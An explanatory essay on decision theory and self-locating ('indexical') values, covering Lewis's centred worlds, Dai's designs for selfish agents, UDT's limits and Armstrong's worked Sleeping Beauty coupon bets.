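David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every fact about it. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain, and the other throws down thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Both want their world to be exactly as it is, and neither much cares which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting the world to be any different.

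Centred worlds, which are possible worlds with an individual marked in them, can represent such wants. *Self-Location and Other-Location* (Ninan 2013) describes possible worlds as "ways the universe might be" and centred worlds as "ways an individual might be". W. V. Quine considered a cat that wants to be on a roof and fears a dog. If a world contains one such cat on a roof and a similar cat in a dog's jaws, a description of the world doesn't settle whether the cat has what it wants. Quine therefore marked a point in space and time, and Lewis suggested marking an inhabitant instead. Lewis sometimes takes the inhabitant to be a person at a particular moment, because people can also be unsure what time it is or be glad that a chore is over.

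With centred worlds, Ann's preferences need four numbers instead of two:

| History | Utility if I am copy 1 | Utility if I am copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 |
| Give | 0 | 2 |

Both copies can have this utility function. They disagree about which history is better only because they have different beliefs about who they are.

Lewis thought that decision theory would change "very little" apart from attaching probabilities and utilities to individuals within worlds. His example is an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who knows that he is lost either in Stanford's library, where the way out is down, or in the Widener library, where it is up. He also knows that there is an amnesiac in each. If both go down, the result is good for Lingens if he is the one at Stanford and bad if he is the one in Widener. Both possibilities are in the same world, so a utility function over worlds can't distinguish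 them.

Lewis's agent changes its probabilities as it perceives things. If an agent never does this, centred worlds make less difference than one might expect. Suppose Ann gives each copy a weight of 1/2 before the copying and neither copy ever changes these weights. Keeping scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5, and giving scores 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1. In general, such an agent gives a history E the score

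U(E) = w1 × u(E, 1) + w2 × u(E, 2),

where u(E, 1) is the utility of being copy 1 in that history. Since the weights are fixed, the score depends only on E, so U is an ordinary per-universe utility function. Copy 1 would therefore give, even after reading the number on her door. Unequal weights could make her keep the money, but copy 2 would then favour copy 1 as well. To make each copy favour herself, we need agents that update on who they are.

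### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asked how one could design an agent that is selfish in the way people seem to be. He listed three possibilities:

- The agent's utility depends on what it perceives. This is how AIXI works, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives.
- The agent's utility depends on the world and never changes, as in UDT, but the utility function includes a detailed description of the agent.
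- The agent's utility depends on the world but changes with experience. For example, the agent might start by caring about everyone, and after each observation stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The design with a built-in description is stable. Dai says the other two are not reflectively consistent, meaning that such agents would want to change themselves, and that both would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. A comment on the post makes the same point with a choice like copy 1's. Before the copying, a selfish Ann would want copy 1 to give, because £2 for one of her future selves is better than £1 for the other. Once copy 1 exists, she would rather keep the £1, so if Ann could alter herself in advance, she would make sure that copy 1 gave.

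The stable design doesn't fit people, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. Dai thought that our selfishness might come from one of the unstable designs, or that we might have started with one and since changed ourselves.

Dai returned to the problem in 2023 in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, writing that UDT "solves" it only by assuming, through the "type signature" of its utility function, that agents have no indexical values. A type signature specifies a function's inputs and outputs. UDT's utility function takes the execution histories of world programs and returns a number, and nothing in a history indicates which of its inhabitants is "me". People seem to have indexical values anyway, and Dai listed how to handle this as one of the major open problems in decision theory. Ambient decision theory has the same difficulty. Its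 U is a single number, so "the reward I get" doesn't define U in a universe where two copies of the agent get different rewards.

### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

In the 2023 post, Dai also asked whether UDT is right to treat different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists or is a particular observer. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. "Halfers" think she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up. "Thirders" think she should give heads 1/3, because there are three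 possible wakings she can't tell apart and only one of them follows heads.

Armstrong turned this into a decision problem. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. To find the most she should pay, Armstrong uses only the coin's ordinary probabilities and asks what she would have wanted on Sunday. She can't distinguish the wakings, so she will buy every time or not at all. If the price is £x and she adds up her gains across wakings, buying has an expected value of

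1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive when x is below 2/3. If she averages her gains across wakings, the expected value is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

which is positive when x is below 1/2. At a price of 60p, the Beauty who adds expects to gain 10p and the one who averages expects to lose 10p.

Beauties with different probabilities can also arrive at these prices:

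| Probability of tails | What Beauty counts after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Both purchases | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Only this purchase | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | Only this purchase, or the average of both | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | Both purchases | 4/5 |

An observer who sees Beauty pay up to 2/3 can't tell whether she thinks tails is more likely or cares about both purchases. Changing the number of wakings doesn't help. With nine wakings after tails, a thirder who counts only the current purchase will pay up to 9/10, and so will a Beauty who gives heads and tails even odds but adds up all her purchases. Ann and Dora chose alike because of the same trade-off between probability and utility.

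Philosophers have used bets like these to argue about which probability is correct. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), such arguments generally favour thirders, though some people think a halfer can resist them by adopting evidential decision theory. The table helps explain why, since a halfer who treats buying now as evidence that she also buys at the other waking counts both purchases, and so pays as much as a thirder who counts only one.

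The averaging Beauty's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she includes n people outside the experiment, who gain and lose nothing, the highest price she will pay is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.64 when n is 8, and approaches 2/3 as n grows. Armstrong compares this with a well-known problem for halfers, whose probabilities change with the group of observers they think they belong to.

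### Naming one person in each universe

So far Beauty has cared about all her wakings. To see what a selfish Beauty would do, Armstrong uses a version in which a machine creates people after the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability. If it lands tails, the machine creates both. The two are identical except for their labels, and each person created is offered a coupon.

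In Armstrong's terms, a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about what happens to her. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also cares about Snow White when only Snow White exists, because the two have the same psychology, but cares only about herself when both exist.

| Universe | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
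| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physically selfish agent's expected utility is 1/2 − 3x/4, so she pays up to 2/3. The psychologically selfish agent's is 1/2 − x, so she pays up to 1/2. Both columns are per-universe utility functions, so we can express a kind of selfishness this way by naming a person. But we have to decide who counts as that person in each universe, and this decision can change what the agent does.

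Sleeping Beauty and Snow White also need a reason to follow these calculations. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* notes that we can't ask what an agent would have committed to before the toss, since no agent exists then. Armstrong instead assumes that agents should make the same decisions in any two situations that offer the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities to each agent. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object, because neither woman's choice causes the other's.

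Sleeping Beauty and Snow White don't know whose interests to count, but this doesn't matter because their positions are symmetrical. It matters when two copies get different rewards. Suppose Ann's utility function counts only copy 1's money, and both copies inherit it. Copy 2 would then give up £1 of her own to get copy 1 a penny, so she isn't selfish. One commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* said that a stable agent could care about a particular individual, but was describing an agent other than that individual. Ann's bodyguard, for example, might have such a utility function.

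If we gave each copy a utility function that names her, at least one copy would end up with different values from Ann's, because Ann has only one utility function before the copying. Another suggestion in the comments was that a selfish agent doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because it can point to itself. The number that marks where a file begins on one computer's disk will pick out different data on another computer. Similarly, the same instruction in two brains could pick out two different people. This may explain how babies can become selfish without a built-in self-description. But if the instruction refers to copy 1 in one brain and to copy 2 in the other, it is an indexical, and the copies will again disagree about the same two histories.

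### Giving up indexical values

Another reply is that agents who could change themselves wouldn't keep such values for long. Armstrong considers selfishness an unstable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. For example, before Ann is copied, she has a reason to remove the selfishness that would make copy 1 keep the £1.

This argument depends on when Ann considers it. Copy 1 loses the £1, and once she has read the number on her door, her selfish values give her no reason to change. The argument applies to agents that foresee the copying and can bind their later selves, but it doesn't show that copy 1 is making a mistake if nobody bound her.

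It also doesn't settle which values the agent should end up with. Dai points out that an AI with changing values would freeze the values it had at the time. If Ann did this the night before, she would freeze an equal concern for both copies, whereas copy 1 would freeze a concern for copy 1. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and go back to earlier ones. But someone who went back to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai didn't know whether we should freeze our values, go back to earlier ones or keep our inconsistent way of deciding.

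### Keeping indexical values

The remaining reply is that nothing is wrong with indexical values and utility functions should have room for them. Lewis compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be somewhere good, whether that means a good possible world or a good place within one. We may admire the crusader more, but a general theory of choice should describe both.

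One way to express self-centred preferences is to define outcomes by reference to the decider. A reader of *SUDT*, a post that presents a simplified version of UDT, proposed distinguishing good and bad futures in the decider's own world from those in other worlds. An agent that is indifferent to futures in other worlds refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because after heads it doesn't care what happens after tails. The post's author accepted that an agent with these preferences should refuse, since decision theory doesn't determine what agents should value.

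But the author had doubts about using such preferences to imitate updating, because they require a utility for universes in which the agent doesn't exist. This number makes no difference if the agent will exist whatever it does. Suppose, though, that one option leads to a universe where the agent exists and has a utility of 5, and the other to a universe where it never exists. The choice then depends on whether the number is above or below 5, and the idea of updating doesn't determine what the number should be.

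Centred worlds don't need this number, because a universe without the agent has no one to mark as "me". But they require the agent to update on who it is, so it loses the advantage of planning for both copies. Ann's copies get £1 between them if she updates and £2 if she doesn't. People who think a rational agent should never have a reason to bind its later selves will count this against indexical values. Those who think of the copies as two people, each with her own interests, can reply that copy 1 has no more reason to give up £1 for copy 2 than for a stranger.
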